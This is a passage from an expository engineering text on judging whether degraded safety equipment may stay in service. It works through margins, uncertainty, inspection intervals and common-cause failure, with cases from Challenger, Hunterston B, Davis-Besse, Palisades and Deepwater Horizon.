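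Congress asked the National Research Council to review the method, and the resulting report, *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009), was broadly favourable. It called QMU a "sound and valuable framework" and urged the laboratories to use it more. In the chapter *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the reviewers considered the ratio M/U most useful for tracking change. Designers can, for instance, plot it against the age of the gas in a warhead's gas bottle to decide when to replace the bottle.

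The reviewers did not accept that a ratio above one was enough, and the laboratories also said that M/U should be significantly greater than one. Part of the difficulty was that the laboratories had no agreed definition of U. Some uncertainties covered one standard deviation and others two. Support B passes with a ratio of 1.25 if U covers one standard deviation, but fails with 0.63 if U covers two. Without a definition of U, "M/U = 1.25" could describe either support B with one standard deviation or the much safer support A with two.

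The estimates of U were also incomplete. The laboratories had put most of their effort into varying the inputs to their computer models and seeing how the results changed. This misses errors in the models themselves, including physical effects that are left out or treated crudely. The models had four adjustable settings, or "knobs", that scientists tuned to match past nuclear tests, and the reviewers considered these the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. The reviewers also found that the laboratories had not identified every point at which a warhead could fail, so a good ratio at each known point did not guarantee that the warhead would work.

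The reviewers also raised the problem that a probability can mean two different things. Suppose a laboratory reports a 90 per cent chance of success. This may mean that nine warheads in ten will work because manufacturing varies, in which case using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99 per cent. It may instead mean that scientists are 90 per cent sure of a physical constant. Then either all the warheads work or none do, and using a second one doesn't help. The reviewers recommended that the laboratories look for ways to report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The distinction also applies to support B, because measurement can reduce ignorance about the support but not variation in the loads it will meet.

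The audit for Congress had already found that Los Alamos and Livermore calculated and combined uncertainties differently. The agency in charge of the laboratories replied that they had put QMU into practice effectively and that the auditors had given them too little credit. The National Research Council welcomed QMU's growing role in the annual assessments but warned against treating it as their sole justification. Expert judgement remained essential, especially for estimating U.

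### Lower factors for temporary operation

A component with a known defect often has to meet a less demanding standard while it waits for repair than it did when new. The NRC lets plants judge degraded pipe supports by Appendix F of Section III of the ASME code until the supports comply with the licence again. Appendix F is for severe and unlikely loads, under which the code allows some permanent bending or stretching as long as the component does not fail. Plants may also use calculations that model how the metal behaves after it starts to deform permanently.

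*Evaluation of Degraded and Nonconforming Conditions*, by the engineering firm Becht, places Appendix F last in a series of checks for pipes that have lost metal. Engineers first check whether the loss is within normal manufacturing tolerance, then whether the wall still meets the design code. If it does not, they try special rules for thinned pipe, then a calculation in which the metal stays elastic, and only then Appendix F's limits, which allow permanent deformation. Becht recommends keeping at least about 1/16 inch of wall to prevent pinhole leaks, whatever the detailed stress calculations show.

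Engineers have good reasons to accept a lower factor for a few months. The original design had to allow for decades of wear, corrosion and repeated loading, while the temporary judgement covers much less of each. Engineers can also measure the installed support, whereas its designers had to allow for manufacturing variation. Permanent bending matters less if the plant will soon replace the support.

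A shorter period also makes a severe earthquake less likely before the repair. Code writers can account for this when they set a temporary limit, but the operator must still judge the component as if the earthquake will happen.

A small factor on one quantity may be a large margin on another. When a pipe has exceeded its stress limit for expanding and contracting with heat, Becht suggests a factor of 2 on stress. In the formula the firm uses, fatigue life varies inversely with the fifth power of stress, so this equals a factor of 32 on the number of cycles. A pipe predicted by the formula to crack after 32,000 cycles could run for 1,000. The factor of 2 can't be compared directly with the 1.36 for the corroded pipe, because they apply to different quantities.

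Section XI of the code normally has no provision for temporarily accepting flaws in pressure-holding parts. Its Appendix U makes an exception for some parts in Classes 2 and 3, of the code's three safety classes, if their systems run at no more than 200°F and 275 psi. Appendix U covers only whether the part will hold together. A cracked pipe might do that and still leak too much water, so the operator must show separately that the system can do its job.

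The NRC does not allow this temporary relief for Class 1 parts, which form the boundary around the reactor's cooling water. If a flaw there meets neither the code's ordinary standards nor an alternative the agency has accepted, the operator must declare the part inoperable. The agency reasons that the safety function is too important to accept a lower standard, and that a flaw that size indicates damage that could get worse if the part stays in service.

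Another reason for the strict rule on the reactor coolant boundary is that a large break there is itself an accident. It drains water from around the fuel and leaves the plant dependent on its emergency pumps. A broken pipe support matters mainly if something else goes wrong, such as an earthquake. The rule may force a plant to shut down over a flaw that would have held until the next planned outage. But to keep running safely, the operator would have to be right about the flaw's size, its growth and the toughness of the metal, and an error in any of them could start the accident that the other safety systems exist to handle.

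### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA officials had praised the design in 1973 and said that the paired rings increased reliability.

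Feynman was a member of that commission, and his *Personal Observations* form an appendix to its report. He describes how officials considered whether Challenger was safe to launch after hot gas had eroded a ring on an earlier flight. The erosion had reached one-third of the ring's radius. Engineers had found in an experiment that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. The officials therefore claimed "a safety factor of three".

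Feynman thought the O-rings had no safety factor at all. If a new bridge carries its expected load but a crack appears a third of the way through a beam, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings "were not designed to erode", so erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and nobody could infer safety from it.

Taken literally, this argument would rule out much of the work engineers do on damaged equipment. Nobody designed the 30-inch pipe to lose 40 per cent of its wall in one place, yet burst tests on similar pipes give good grounds for calculating how much pressure it can still hold. An engineer may also be able to work out the remaining strength of a cracked beam.

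The bridge example is more convincing as a warning against confusing two safety factors. The designers meant the beam to carry three times the expected load without cracking, but it cracked at the expected load, so it has no margin against cracking. Its safety factor against collapse may still be greater than one, but an engineer has to calculate that factor separately, for a beam with a crack that may be growing. The shuttle officials compared erosion with the depth at which a ring fails, although the design called for no erosion.

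Feynman's better argument is that nobody understood the erosion well enough to predict it. An operator can measure a corroded pipe, watch the damage grow over months or years and repair it before it reaches a limit, but the O-rings eroded during flight, so an inspection before launch could not show how deep the damage would be. The one-third figure was the demand on an earlier flight, and the damage varied between flights and between joints for reasons nobody could explain. In the terms used for supports A and B, the officials had one value for demand and no reliable estimate of its spread.

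NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but engineers had fitted it to data without fully understanding the physics. Some data points were twice as high as the fitted curve and others half as high, so erosion could easily be twice what the model predicted. That would cut the safety factor from 3 to 1.5. Feynman adds that other numbers in the model were similarly uncertain. If one of those also doubled the erosion, the factor would be 0.75 and the ring would fail.

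The cutting experiment also tested only failure from erosion. On some flights, hot gas had blown past a ring, which Feynman took as evidence that a ring could fail with little or no erosion. A safety factor based on the depth of a cut could not account for that kind of failure.

Feynman found similar reasoning about cracked turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. The original certification rule required two samples of a part to run without failure for twice the permitted time, and the FAA counted a crack in a blade as a failure. The earliest known cracks in the shuttle engine's blades appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and that became the permitted time. Under the original rule, with cracks counted as failures, the limit would have been half that, or about 688 seconds. Cracking may also have begun before 1,375 seconds, because the last inspection to find no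 cracks was at 1,100 seconds.

NASA defended the 1,900-second limit as half of the 3,800 seconds that one turbine had run without cracks. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. NASA also argued that a blade should count as a failure only if it broke completely. By that definition no engine had failed, and mechanics could inspect the blades and replace any that had cracked.

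Feynman wrote that this argument "may in fact be true", but asked how well anyone knew that cracks always grew too slowly to break a blade during a mission. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and no blade had broken. The FAA was considering rules that would count the time a crack takes to grow as extra margin, but only after careful analysis with established models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials. According to Feynman, the shuttle engine met none of those conditions.

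## Setting how long the judgement may stand

A component that passes today has to keep passing until someone next inspects or repairs it. An accident could begin on the last day of that period, and the component would then have to work for the whole mission time. Suppose the worn cooling pump delivers 540 gallons a minute, loses three gallons a minute with each month of ordinary use, and would lose another half gallon a minute with each day of a 30-day accident. To still deliver 500 at the end of the accident, it has to start at 515. It will fall to 515 in about eight months. An engineer who ignored the mission time and compared 540 with 500 would have allowed about 13.

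### How long the corroded pipe can wait

The 30-inch pipe, with corrosion 40 per cent of the way through its wall, had a safety factor of 1.36 at its operating pressure of 936 psi. A required factor of 1.25 would allow the failure pressure to fall from 1,274 psi to 1,170 psi. By the Modified B31G formula, it reaches 1,170 psi when the corrosion is 51.3 per cent of the way through the wall. The wall is 0.375 inch thick, so the corrosion can deepen by another 0.042 inch, which would take 10.6 years at 0.004 inch a year.

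The inspection tool's depth readings can be wrong by ten percentage points, which is equivalent to more than nine years of corrosion. If the pit is already 50 per cent deep, only 0.005 inch of growth is left, which would take 1.2 years.

Both results are for a pit that stays 6 inches long. Pits usually spread as they deepen, and at 50 per cent depth this one would fail the requirement once it was about 6.3 inches long.

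The growth rate is hard to establish too. Operators often estimate it by comparing two inspections, and both readings contain errors. The tool's error has a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, so the difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation of about 11 points, or 0.041 inch. If the inspections are five years apart, that is 0.008 inch a year, twice the growth rate the operator is trying to measure. A single pit can therefore appear to have become shallower. Operators get a better estimate from many pits in similar conditions, or from one pit that they have exposed and measured by hand, but an average across many pits gives little information about the fastest-growing one.

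Because of such errors, an operator should schedule the next inspection before the calculated life runs out. For pressure vessels, the American inspection code API 510 generally limits the interval between internal inspections to half the remaining life, or ten years if that is shorter. The same rule would limit the interval for the pipe, which has 1.2 years of calculated life left, to about seven months.

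### Steam generator tubes

American nuclear plants routinely make this kind of forecast for their steam generators. In a pressurised water reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin metal tubes and boils the clean water around them. If a tube bursts, reactor water escapes into the steam system and may reach the atmosphere without passing through the containment building.

The plants' technical specifications require each tube to withstand three times the pressure difference across its wall at normal full power, and 1.4 times the difference in a design basis accident. If those differences are 1,350 and 2,560 psi, the tube must hold 4,050 psi to meet the first requirement and 3,584 psi to meet the second. A tube that would burst at 3,800 psi could withstand 1.48 times the accident pressure difference, but it fails the first requirement, so the plant may not leave it in service.

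After each inspection, engineers make two assessments. In *condition monitoring*, they check whether the tubes met the requirements at the end of the operating period just finished. In the *operational assessment*, they forecast whether the tubes will meet them at the end of the next one. Because the plant repairs the defective tubes it finds, the forecast has to cover cracks the inspection missed and cracks that have not started yet.

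Condition monitoring also tests the previous forecast. Suppose engineers predicted that the weakest tube's burst pressure would fall from 5,000 to 4,600 psi in 18 months, and it fell to 4,200. The tube passes, but it weakened twice as fast as predicted. At that rate, it will reach the required minimum of 4,050 psi in a little over three months. The plant would have to repair the tube or inspect it again much sooner, and check which other tubes' forecasts assumed the same slow degradation.

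The Palisades plant in Michigan shows how hard forecasting becomes when the past is a poor guide. It was permanently shut down in May 2022, but its owner, Holtec, then decided to restart it, which no American owner had tried before with a permanently closed reactor. During the shutdown, control of the water chemistry in the reactor's cooling system lapsed. *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of experts that advises the NRC, lists 1,032 degraded tubes out of 16,438, or about 6 per cent.

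The licence allowed only one remedy for a defective tube, plugging both ends, but a plugged tube carries no water and transfers no heat. Holtec wanted to fit sleeves instead, short lengths of tube that cover the damaged part from inside, and applied for a licence amendment in February 2025. It had finished the sleeving by September, but could not use the steam generators until the NRC approved the work. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* is the letter that granted the amendment. To recover more heat transfer, Holtec also reopened about half of the 600 tubes that the plant had plugged as a precaution in 1990.

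A sleeve deals with a crack that inspectors have already found. The committee was more concerned with how fast other cracks would grow, because poor chemistry and deferred maintenance might have made stress corrosion cracking more common. It wanted the operational assessment to allow for that uncertainty when setting the next inspection date, and it advised inspectors to scrutinise any rise in leakage from the tubes. It still judged that Holtec was managing the tubes under well-established industry guidance, and it cited more than ten years of successful operation with sleeves at another plant. The forecast has not yet been tested in service. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Palisades* (2026), Holtec had completed the last major restart projects by July 2026 but had no restart date.

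### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

Owners can repair tubes, but they can't replace the graphite core of an advanced gas-cooled reactor, a type that only the UK has built. Each of the two reactors at Hunterston B, in Scotland, had about 3,000 graphite bricks around its fuel channels. Keys and slots locked the bricks together. Decades of radiation shrink the bricks and eventually crack them, starting at the slots. If enough bricks crack and move, the channels may bend, and the control rods that shut down the reactor may stick.

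The operator, EDF, had to show that the rods would still go in during an earthquake of a size expected once in 10,000 years. It used two limits on the number of cracked bricks. The *damage tolerance level*, then 700 cracked bricks, was the number its analysis had shown to be safe. The *operational allowance*, 350, was the number it intended never to exceed between inspections.

*Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019), by the British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the next inspection. Before inspecting Reactor 3 in March 2018, EDF told ONR that if it found more than 13 newly cracked bricks in the sample, it would need a new safety case before restarting. It found 25. Fourteen had cracked in the expected way. The other 11 had cracked because a crack opening in another brick had broken them, a process EDF's forecasts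 had left out. EDF's estimate for the whole core, at 99.9 per cent confidence, was 505 cracked bricks.

EDF kept Reactor 3 shut, revised its forecasts and proposed new limits of 700 and 1,331 cracked bricks, first for Reactor 4. For the higher figure, it assumed that every brick in the middle layers of the central core was cracked, along with a fifth of those in the layer above.

### Why the regulator accepted higher limits

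The old level of 700 cracked bricks was the most that EDF had analysed. The core had not been shown to fail above that level, so EDF could justify a higher one by analysing a more heavily damaged core, much as an engineer can justify a thinner vessel wall with a more detailed model. The number of cracked bricks is also a crude measure of damage. ONR's inspectors accepted that a brick with one crack open by less than 6 mm behaves almost like an intact one. Wider cracks and bricks in several pieces matter much more.

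In August 2019 ONR agreed that Reactor 4 could run for four months. Reactor 4 was about nine months behind Reactor 3, so ONR's inspectors could use Reactor 3's core to see roughly what Reactor 4's would become. The graphite inspector gave this comparison considerable weight, because without such data some of EDF's past predictions had proved "not wholly accurate". The inspector also wanted better evidence about debris from cracked bricks, which could block the cooling gas. ONR (2019) told the public that the reactor's longer-term condition "remains uncertain".

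The case for restarting Reactor 3 followed a year later. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) compares EDF's forecasts with the damage it had analysed. The forecasts are meant to be pessimistic.

| Cracked bricks in Reactor 3 | After 6 months | After 12 months | Damage tolerance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 781 | 943 | 1,331 |
| One crack, open 6–12 mm | 109 | 224 | 831 |
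| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 22 | 28 | 200 |
| Two or more cracks | 49 | 68 | 300 |

The forecast of 781 exceeded both the old damage tolerance level and the operational allowance of 700 that EDF had proposed for Reactor 4 the year before. By the time of the forecast, EDF had stopped using an operational allowance. ONR replied that exceeding these figures did not weaken the case, since a large gap remained between 781 and 1,331, and a separate ONR assessment described the old allowance as arbitrary. That is fair as engineering, but the arbitrary limit had been useful in 2018, when it was one of the reasons Reactor 3 did not keep running on the basis of a wrong forecast.

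In its new earthquake analysis, EDF also found two earlier mistakes. Its model of the core had not properly represented the rocking of the building, and the keys at the ends of the bricks could be up to 45 per cent weaker than it had assumed. The corrected analysis showed that an earthquake would overload far more keys, and that some of those failures might crack more bricks. EDF estimated that an earthquake could leave up to 100 more bricks with two or more cracks. Together with the 49 already forecast, that made about 150, half the level it had analysed.

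The inspector noted that EDF had demonstrated no margin beyond 1,331, which now appeared to be "a limit of tolerance". The analysis contained cautious assumptions, but EDF had not calculated how much margin they provided. ONR therefore relied on the gap between the forecast and the limit. It also had the forecast updated with findings from the latest inspection of Reactor 4, and its independent advisers obtained similar results.

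ONR limited the permission to about six months. The forecast for the second half-year was 162 more cracked bricks, and at that rate the core would reach 1,331 about 20 months later. The short limit made sense because cracking might speed up, and because only inspection had revealed the last unforeseen process. The reactor also had 12 control rods that were more flexible than the rest and could shut it down by themselves, and a nitrogen system to keep it shut down. ONR counted these as extra protection, while the safety case relied on all the rods going in.

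ONR (2021) allowed each reactor a last period of about six months before EDF began removing the fuel. The station closed in January 2022.

### The critics and the remaining reactors

Campaigners object that a limit is meaningless if it rises whenever a reactor approaches it. In a petition published in nuclear-news' *Shut down the radiation-damaged Heysham nuclear reactors now* (2026), they accuse ONR of adjusting safety limits "year on year" at another site to accommodate the cracking. The limits at Hunterston B did rise after the damage had reached them. But Reactor 3 stood idle for more than two years while EDF made its case, and then got permission to run for six months, so ONR did not approve the changes lightly. The petition would be stronger if it identified an error in the analysis behind the new limits.

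A more serious criticism is that the forecasts may be unreliable. The Ferret's *Alarm over bid to keep cracked reactors running* reports that ONR assessed the more badly cracked reactor at Torness, a later Scottish station, in June 2024 and found "shortfalls" in EDF's crack predictions. ONR said this raised a question over whether EDF could predict the core's future state, but let the reactor run because it considered the risks tolerable. Peter Roche, a consultant and critic of nuclear power, argues that a difference in design could make cracking worse at Torness than at Hunterston B. If EDF can't forecast the cracking well, a larger gap between forecast and limit adds less assurance, and the case depends more on frequent inspection. Outsiders can't judge how far ONR has resolved this, because most of its 2024 assessment is redacted.

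Four of the seven stations of this type are still generating. In July 2026, EDF extended the planned lives of Heysham 1 and Hartlepool by two years, to March 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF extends life of UK's Heysham 1 and Hartlepool* (2026). Torness and Heysham 2 have the same closing date. EDF's board did not need the regulator's approval to set the dates, but EDF still needs a valid safety case to run the reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *EDF confirms extension for two UK reactors* calls such dates forecasts that depend on regular graphite inspections.

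EDF has prepared a further safety case for Torness and Heysham 2, which ONR describes as justifying more core damage than the existing one allows. The lead reactors at both stations were approaching the existing case's limit on core burn-up, a measure of how much energy the fuel has produced. The Ferret reports that ONR met EDF 23 times about cracking at Torness between April 2025 and April 2026 and formally demanded action on safety issues.

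### Davis-Besse

The forecast at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, covered the wrong kind of damage. In 2001 inspectors at another plant found cracks running round the nozzles through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. Pressure inside the vessel could eject a nozzle cracked in this way, leaving a hole. In August the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could wait.

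FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refuelling outage in spring 2002. It argued that inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 had shown no leaking nozzles, and that any crack which had started since would not grow large enough to eject a nozzle before the outage. The NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but agreed to let it run until 16 February at the latest, about seven weeks later than they had wanted. They judged that the added risk over those weeks was small. FirstEnergy also agreed to run the reactor slightly cooler, which slows cracking, and to assign an operator to switch the emergency pumps to their second water source after a leak.

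The inspection found leaking cracks in three nozzles. In March 2002, workers repairing one of them discovered a cavity in the steel beside it. Water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and corroded the vessel head, which was more than 6 inches thick, down to its stainless steel lining. The cavity was 4 to 5 inches across at its widest. The lining, nominally 3/8 inch thick and designed to resist corrosion rather than carry the pressure, was holding back water at more than 2,000 psi and had begun to bulge.

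The seven weeks probably made little difference to the size of the cavity. FirstEnergy's investigation concluded that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years, which implies an average of about 1.6 inches a year, or 0.2 inch in seven weeks. The greater mistake was to assume that the head had been sound at the start. Boric acid deposits had hidden parts of it during the earlier inspections, and FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about them. A forecast of crack growth could not make up for incomplete inspections.

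Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, working for the NRC, later estimated that the vessel's lining would have burst after another 2 to 13 months of operation as the cavity widened. In 2004 the NRC put the chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, although this included the risk from other faults found at the plant. Consultants supporting FirstEnergy's insurance claim argued in 2006 that most of the cavity had formed within weeks, shortly before the shutdown. This contradicted the company's earlier account, so the NRC demanded an explanation. If the consultants were right, an annual corrosion rate would have been useless for choosing an inspection date.

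### Buying time with compensatory measures

An operator can sometimes make a judgement last longer by running the equipment differently. Lowering the pressure in the corroded pipe by a tenth, to 842 psi, raises the maximum allowable pit depth at a factor of 1.25 from 51 to 62 per cent. A pit that is already 50 per cent deep would then reach the maximum in about 11 years instead of 1.2.

Under Chapter 0326, a compensatory measure can support a component that is still operable, restore one that is not, or monitor a component so that the plant can act before it becomes inoperable. The NRC expects these measures to be simple and documented, with little effect on the crew. Monitoring adds no capacity, so weekly checks on a weakening pump are useful only if they reveal the decline early enough for someone to respond.

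The measure can also cause harm elsewhere. If a fan fails and the crew props open a door to cool the pump room, the pump may stay cool enough, but the door may also have been there to keep out fire or floodwater. When a measure temporarily changes the plant or its procedures, the operator has to check the effects of that change separately from the original defect.

The NRC is particularly cautious about replacing automatic actions with manual ones. Some automatic systems intervene, for example by shutting down the reactor, before it exceeds a safety limit such as a maximum pressure. The crew may always act to make the plant safe, but the operating company may not call such a system operable on the grounds that someone will do its job by hand.

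For other functions, manual action may be acceptable for a while. Suppose a valve should open automatically and the safety analysis requires it to be open within ten minutes. A worker needs one minute to recognise the alarm, four to reach the valve and two to open it. This calculation leaves three minutes to spare, but the accident may fill the corridor with steam, set off dozens of other alarms or leave too few people on shift. The valve might also reset itself and close again, and emergency procedures may assume that it opened automatically. The plant has to consider these differences from automatic operation, write a procedure and train people in it before relying on manual action. It helps if the NRC has already approved the same action at a similar plant. Even then, the manual action should end promptly once mechanics have repaired the automatic system.

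### When to withdraw the verdict

New information can end a judgement before its expiry date, but the plant's staff have to recognise it despite strong reasons to keep running. It helps to decide beforehand which results would end the judgement. EDF had set a threshold of 13 bricks, so when it found 25, nobody could reasonably claim that the result was within expectations.

A trigger must also leave time to act. The crew sets the cooling pump's trigger the same way as its test limit, by adding ten gallons for gauge error and nine for wear between quarterly tests to the required 515, which gives 534. The pump passes today at 540, but in three months it should read 531, too low to leave it for another quarter. Monthly tests would reduce the wear allowance to three gallons and the trigger to 528, so the pump could stay in service for five months before repair instead of three.

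Davis-Besse had a trigger that was too high to detect the damage. Its technical specifications allowed one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and its leakage in the last years was about 0.2 gallons a minute. Other signs of damage had no limit. From 1999, fine rust repeatedly clogged the filters of radiation monitors in the containment building, and staff responded by changing the filters more often. Rust in the air meant that steel was corroding somewhere, which the forecast of nozzle cracking did not include.

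A new kind of damage should therefore end a judgement even when every measured quantity is within its limit, because the limits were set for a different kind of damage. For the corroded pipe, a crack at the bottom of the pit would end the judgement however deep the pit is, because the formula does not cover cracks. A growth rate above 0.004 inch a year, a length above 6.3 inches, or a plan to raise the pressure again after lowering it to gain time would also end it. If the inspection due in seven months does not take place, the operator has no current evidence about the depth and needs a new justification to keep running the pipe.

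## Checking several weakened components together

A plant may have many operability judgements open at once, each with its own limit and expiry date. Each judgement can be sound even if the components together no longer give enough protection.

Suppose gas from a leak flows past two detectors in a duct, one after the other, and an alarm from either shuts the plant down. Each detector misses 5 per cent of leaks and is allowed to miss up to 10 per cent. Both then deteriorate until they miss 10 per cent, and both still pass.

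If the detectors fail independently, the chance that both miss the same leak is the product of their miss rates. Each detector's miss rate has doubled, so the chance that both miss the leak has quadrupled, from 0.25 per cent to 1 per cent.

Real detectors are seldom fully independent, because one technician may calibrate both wrongly or the same dust may clog both. If a tenth of each detector's misses come from causes that affect both, the pair misses about 0.7 per cent of leaks before the decline and 1.8 per cent after it.

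### The beta-factor model

The figures of 0.7 and 1.8 per cent come from the *beta-factor model*, in which engineers assume that a fixed share of each component's failures, β, has a common cause and that the rest are independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software company's help page, gives the main simplification: when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. If *q* is the miss rate of each detector, then:

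joint miss rate = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

When β is 0.1 and q is 5 per cent, shared misses occur 0.5 per cent of the time. Each detector also misses independently 4.5 per cent of the time, and these misses coincide 0.2 per cent of the time, so both detectors miss together 0.7 per cent of the time. When q is 10 per cent, shared misses rise to 1 per cent and coinciding independent misses to 0.81 per cent, for a total of about 1.8 per cent.

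PTC's version leaves out the chance that independent failures coincide. For a pair of pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the omission hardly matters, because the chance that both fail from a shared cause is one in 10,000, while the chance that both fail independently is less than one in a million. For detectors that each miss a tenth of leaks, engineers need to include both chances.

The shared part also limits how much extra equipment can help. A third detector with a 5 per cent miss rate would lower the joint rate only from 0.70 to 0.51 per cent, whereas assuming independence would give 0.0125 per cent. The model may overstate the joint rate here, since a detector of a different type might not be affected by the common cause.

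Damage can change β as well as q. Suppose the same dust clogged both detectors, so that all the additional misses are shared. The shared part is then 5.5 per cent and the joint miss rate is 5.7 per cent, about eight times what it was. An engineer who kept β at a tenth would report 1.8 per cent. Individual tests give the same results whether all the additional misses are shared or only a tenth of them, so the engineer has to find out why the detectors declined.

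### Single, consequential and common-cause failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a *single failure* as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to do its safety job. If one occurrence disables several components, that still counts as one failure. Many American design criteria require a safety system to work despite a single failure, and designers normally meet them with at least two trains (redundant sets of equipment).

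Suppose engineers discover that both cooling pumps draw water through the same valve. Each pump delivers more than 500 gallons a minute, but the valve would stop both if it stuck shut. If the licence requires the system to survive a single failure, the operator must treat the discovery as a condition and consider whether it calls for an operability determination. If the licence never required redundancy, this guidance does not apply.

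Consequential failures, which the accident itself causes, are easy to miss when engineers keep a separate file for each component. For example, a pump is inoperable if a corroded restraint would let a broken pipe hit it, but the pump's own file may contain only good test results. The NRC expects plants to find such cases mostly when they reconstruct the original design basis or identify new ways for equipment to fail.

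In a *common-cause failure*, several components fail from a shared cause, which need not be an accident. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that these failures matter because they can defeat redundancy. They trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study. Risk analysts look for groups of components likely to fail together. According to the NRC, these components usually have a similar task, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

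Chapter 0326 covers common causes only briefly. It lists reviews of common-cause failures among the activities that may reveal a problem, and extent of condition among the things a determination may cover. NRC is more demanding when it later assesses how much risk a plant's mistake created. Its analysts raise the failure probability of the affected component and also adjust the probability that redundant components fail from the same cause. NRC reports that this second adjustment is often a substantial part of the calculated risk.

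For example, a pump seizes because mechanics used the wrong grease, and the same mechanics serviced the second pump. The second pump passed its last test, so the operator may presume it is operable until there is enough evidence that the grease affects it too. A risk analyst would raise the estimated chance of losing both pumps without waiting for that evidence. The operator can only judge the second pump operable or inoperable, so the verdict cannot record that it is more likely to fail, but the operator can have mechanics check its grease immediately.

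### Counting the same margin twice

Engineers sometimes accept a weak component because another is strong. This reasoning fails when they also use it to accept a weakness in the strong component.

Suppose the two gas detectors fail independently and are together allowed to miss no more than 0.5 per cent of leaks. The first degrades until it misses 10 per cent. The second still misses only 5 per cent, so an engineer calculates a joint miss rate of 0.5 per cent and passes the pair. Later the second also degrades until it misses 10 per cent. Another engineer takes the first detector's miss rate from the original design file, which gives 5 per cent, and again calculates 0.5 per cent. Both engineers' arithmetic is correct, but the design file figure is out of date, and the pair now misses 1 per cent of leaks, twice the limit.

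Engineers can make the same mistake with components that share a reserve. At 85 per cent of its rated capacity, the station battery could still supply about 6 per cent more than its load required, so it can carry one worn motor that raises the load by 4 per cent. A second such motor would bring the increase to 8 per cent, which exceeds the reserve, but the engineer assessing it may accept its 4 per cent against the original 6 per cent unless the first engineer has already deducted the earlier increase.

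A plant can prevent this by recording what each judgement relies on, including the assumed performance of other components and any shared reserve. When one of these changes, engineers then know which judgements to repeat. A list of verdicts alone would not show that ten components marked "operable" all had almost no margin.

The NRC makes the operating shift crew responsible for knowing which conditions affect safety equipment and whether each component is operable. Plants usually record defects in their corrective action programmes, so the crew has the basic information for checking them together. But Chapter 0326 has no section on adding up the effects of several open defects. The agency's findings on common-cause risk suggest that these combined effects are often large, although the findings do not measure how well crews keep track of them.

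### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. The rig's last physical barrier was a blowout preventer, a stack of sealing devices on the seabed. One of them, the *blind shear ram*, was designed to cut the drillpipe with its blades and seal the well.

If the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure, an automatic system called the *deadman* was supposed to close this ram. It had two control pods, blue and yellow, with two computers in each. Any one of the four computers should have been able to close the ram.

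The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes defects in both pods. In the blue pod, wires were missing, broken or disconnected. The board believes this made the pod respond as if the rig's power and communications had failed, which drained its 27-volt battery before the accident. The pod could then no longer open the valves that operated the ram.

In the yellow pod, someone had miswired the valve that closed the ram at high pressure. The valve had two coils, either of which could open it, but the wiring made them work against each other. The yellow pod probably worked anyway because a 9-volt battery for one of its computers had also run down. Only one coil received a signal, so nothing opposed it and the valve opened. Replacing the battery without fixing the wiring would most likely have disabled the last working pod.

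Closing the ram did not seal the well. Pressure had probably buckled the drillpipe, leaving part of it outside the blades. The ram punctured the pipe and restarted the flow, which the crew had stopped a few minutes earlier by closing a different ram. On the board's account, two fully working pods would not have sealed the well either, because both operated the same ram. Other investigators reached different conclusions about when the ram closed, and the board accepts that it cannot rule out all of them.

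### What people knew before the blowout

At least one of the rig's senior subsea supervisors knew about a different weakness. For most of the drilling, the crew used 6⅝-inch pipe, which was beyond the blind shear ram's published cutting capacity. The ram had cut pipe of that size in 2003, but one success did not show that it would do so reliably. Transocean, which operated the rig, had a workaround in which a stronger ram would cut the pipe before the blind shear ram closed over the empty hole. The crew could start this sequence from the rig, but the deadman could not perform it.

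This comes close to double counting. BP and Transocean treated an open blowout preventer as a barrier because they assumed the crew could close it, or that emergency systems would if the crew lost control. Yet with the larger pipe in the well, the workaround depended on the crew. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no documented risk assessment of this arrangement by either company. The arrangement made no difference on 20 April, when the preventer held the smaller, 5½-inch pipe.

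Investigators found the miswiring and the drained batteries only after the accident, but the age of the blue pod's batteries was already on record. They were last replaced in November 2007, according to a February 2010 email cited in the *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), an appendix by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's consultants. The batteries were past the manufacturer's recommended life, but the consultants blamed the wiring for the dead 27-volt battery.

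Transocean's records made it hard to work out which defects belonged to which pod. The rig had three pods, and crews could install any of them in the blue or yellow position. Some records identified a pod by number, others by colour or position, and witnesses disagreed about which pod had been in which position. Transocean's investigation implied that the blue pod's batteries dated from 2009, but the consultants concluded that the pod in that position was the spare, which had older batteries.

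Crews regularly tested the blind shear ram, but they used a low-pressure circuit that bypassed the miswired valve. The consultants found no evidence that anyone had tested the deadman before sending the preventer to the seabed, and American rules did not require such a test. According to a 2003 study for the offshore regulator, diagnostics for such systems were "essentially nonexistent".

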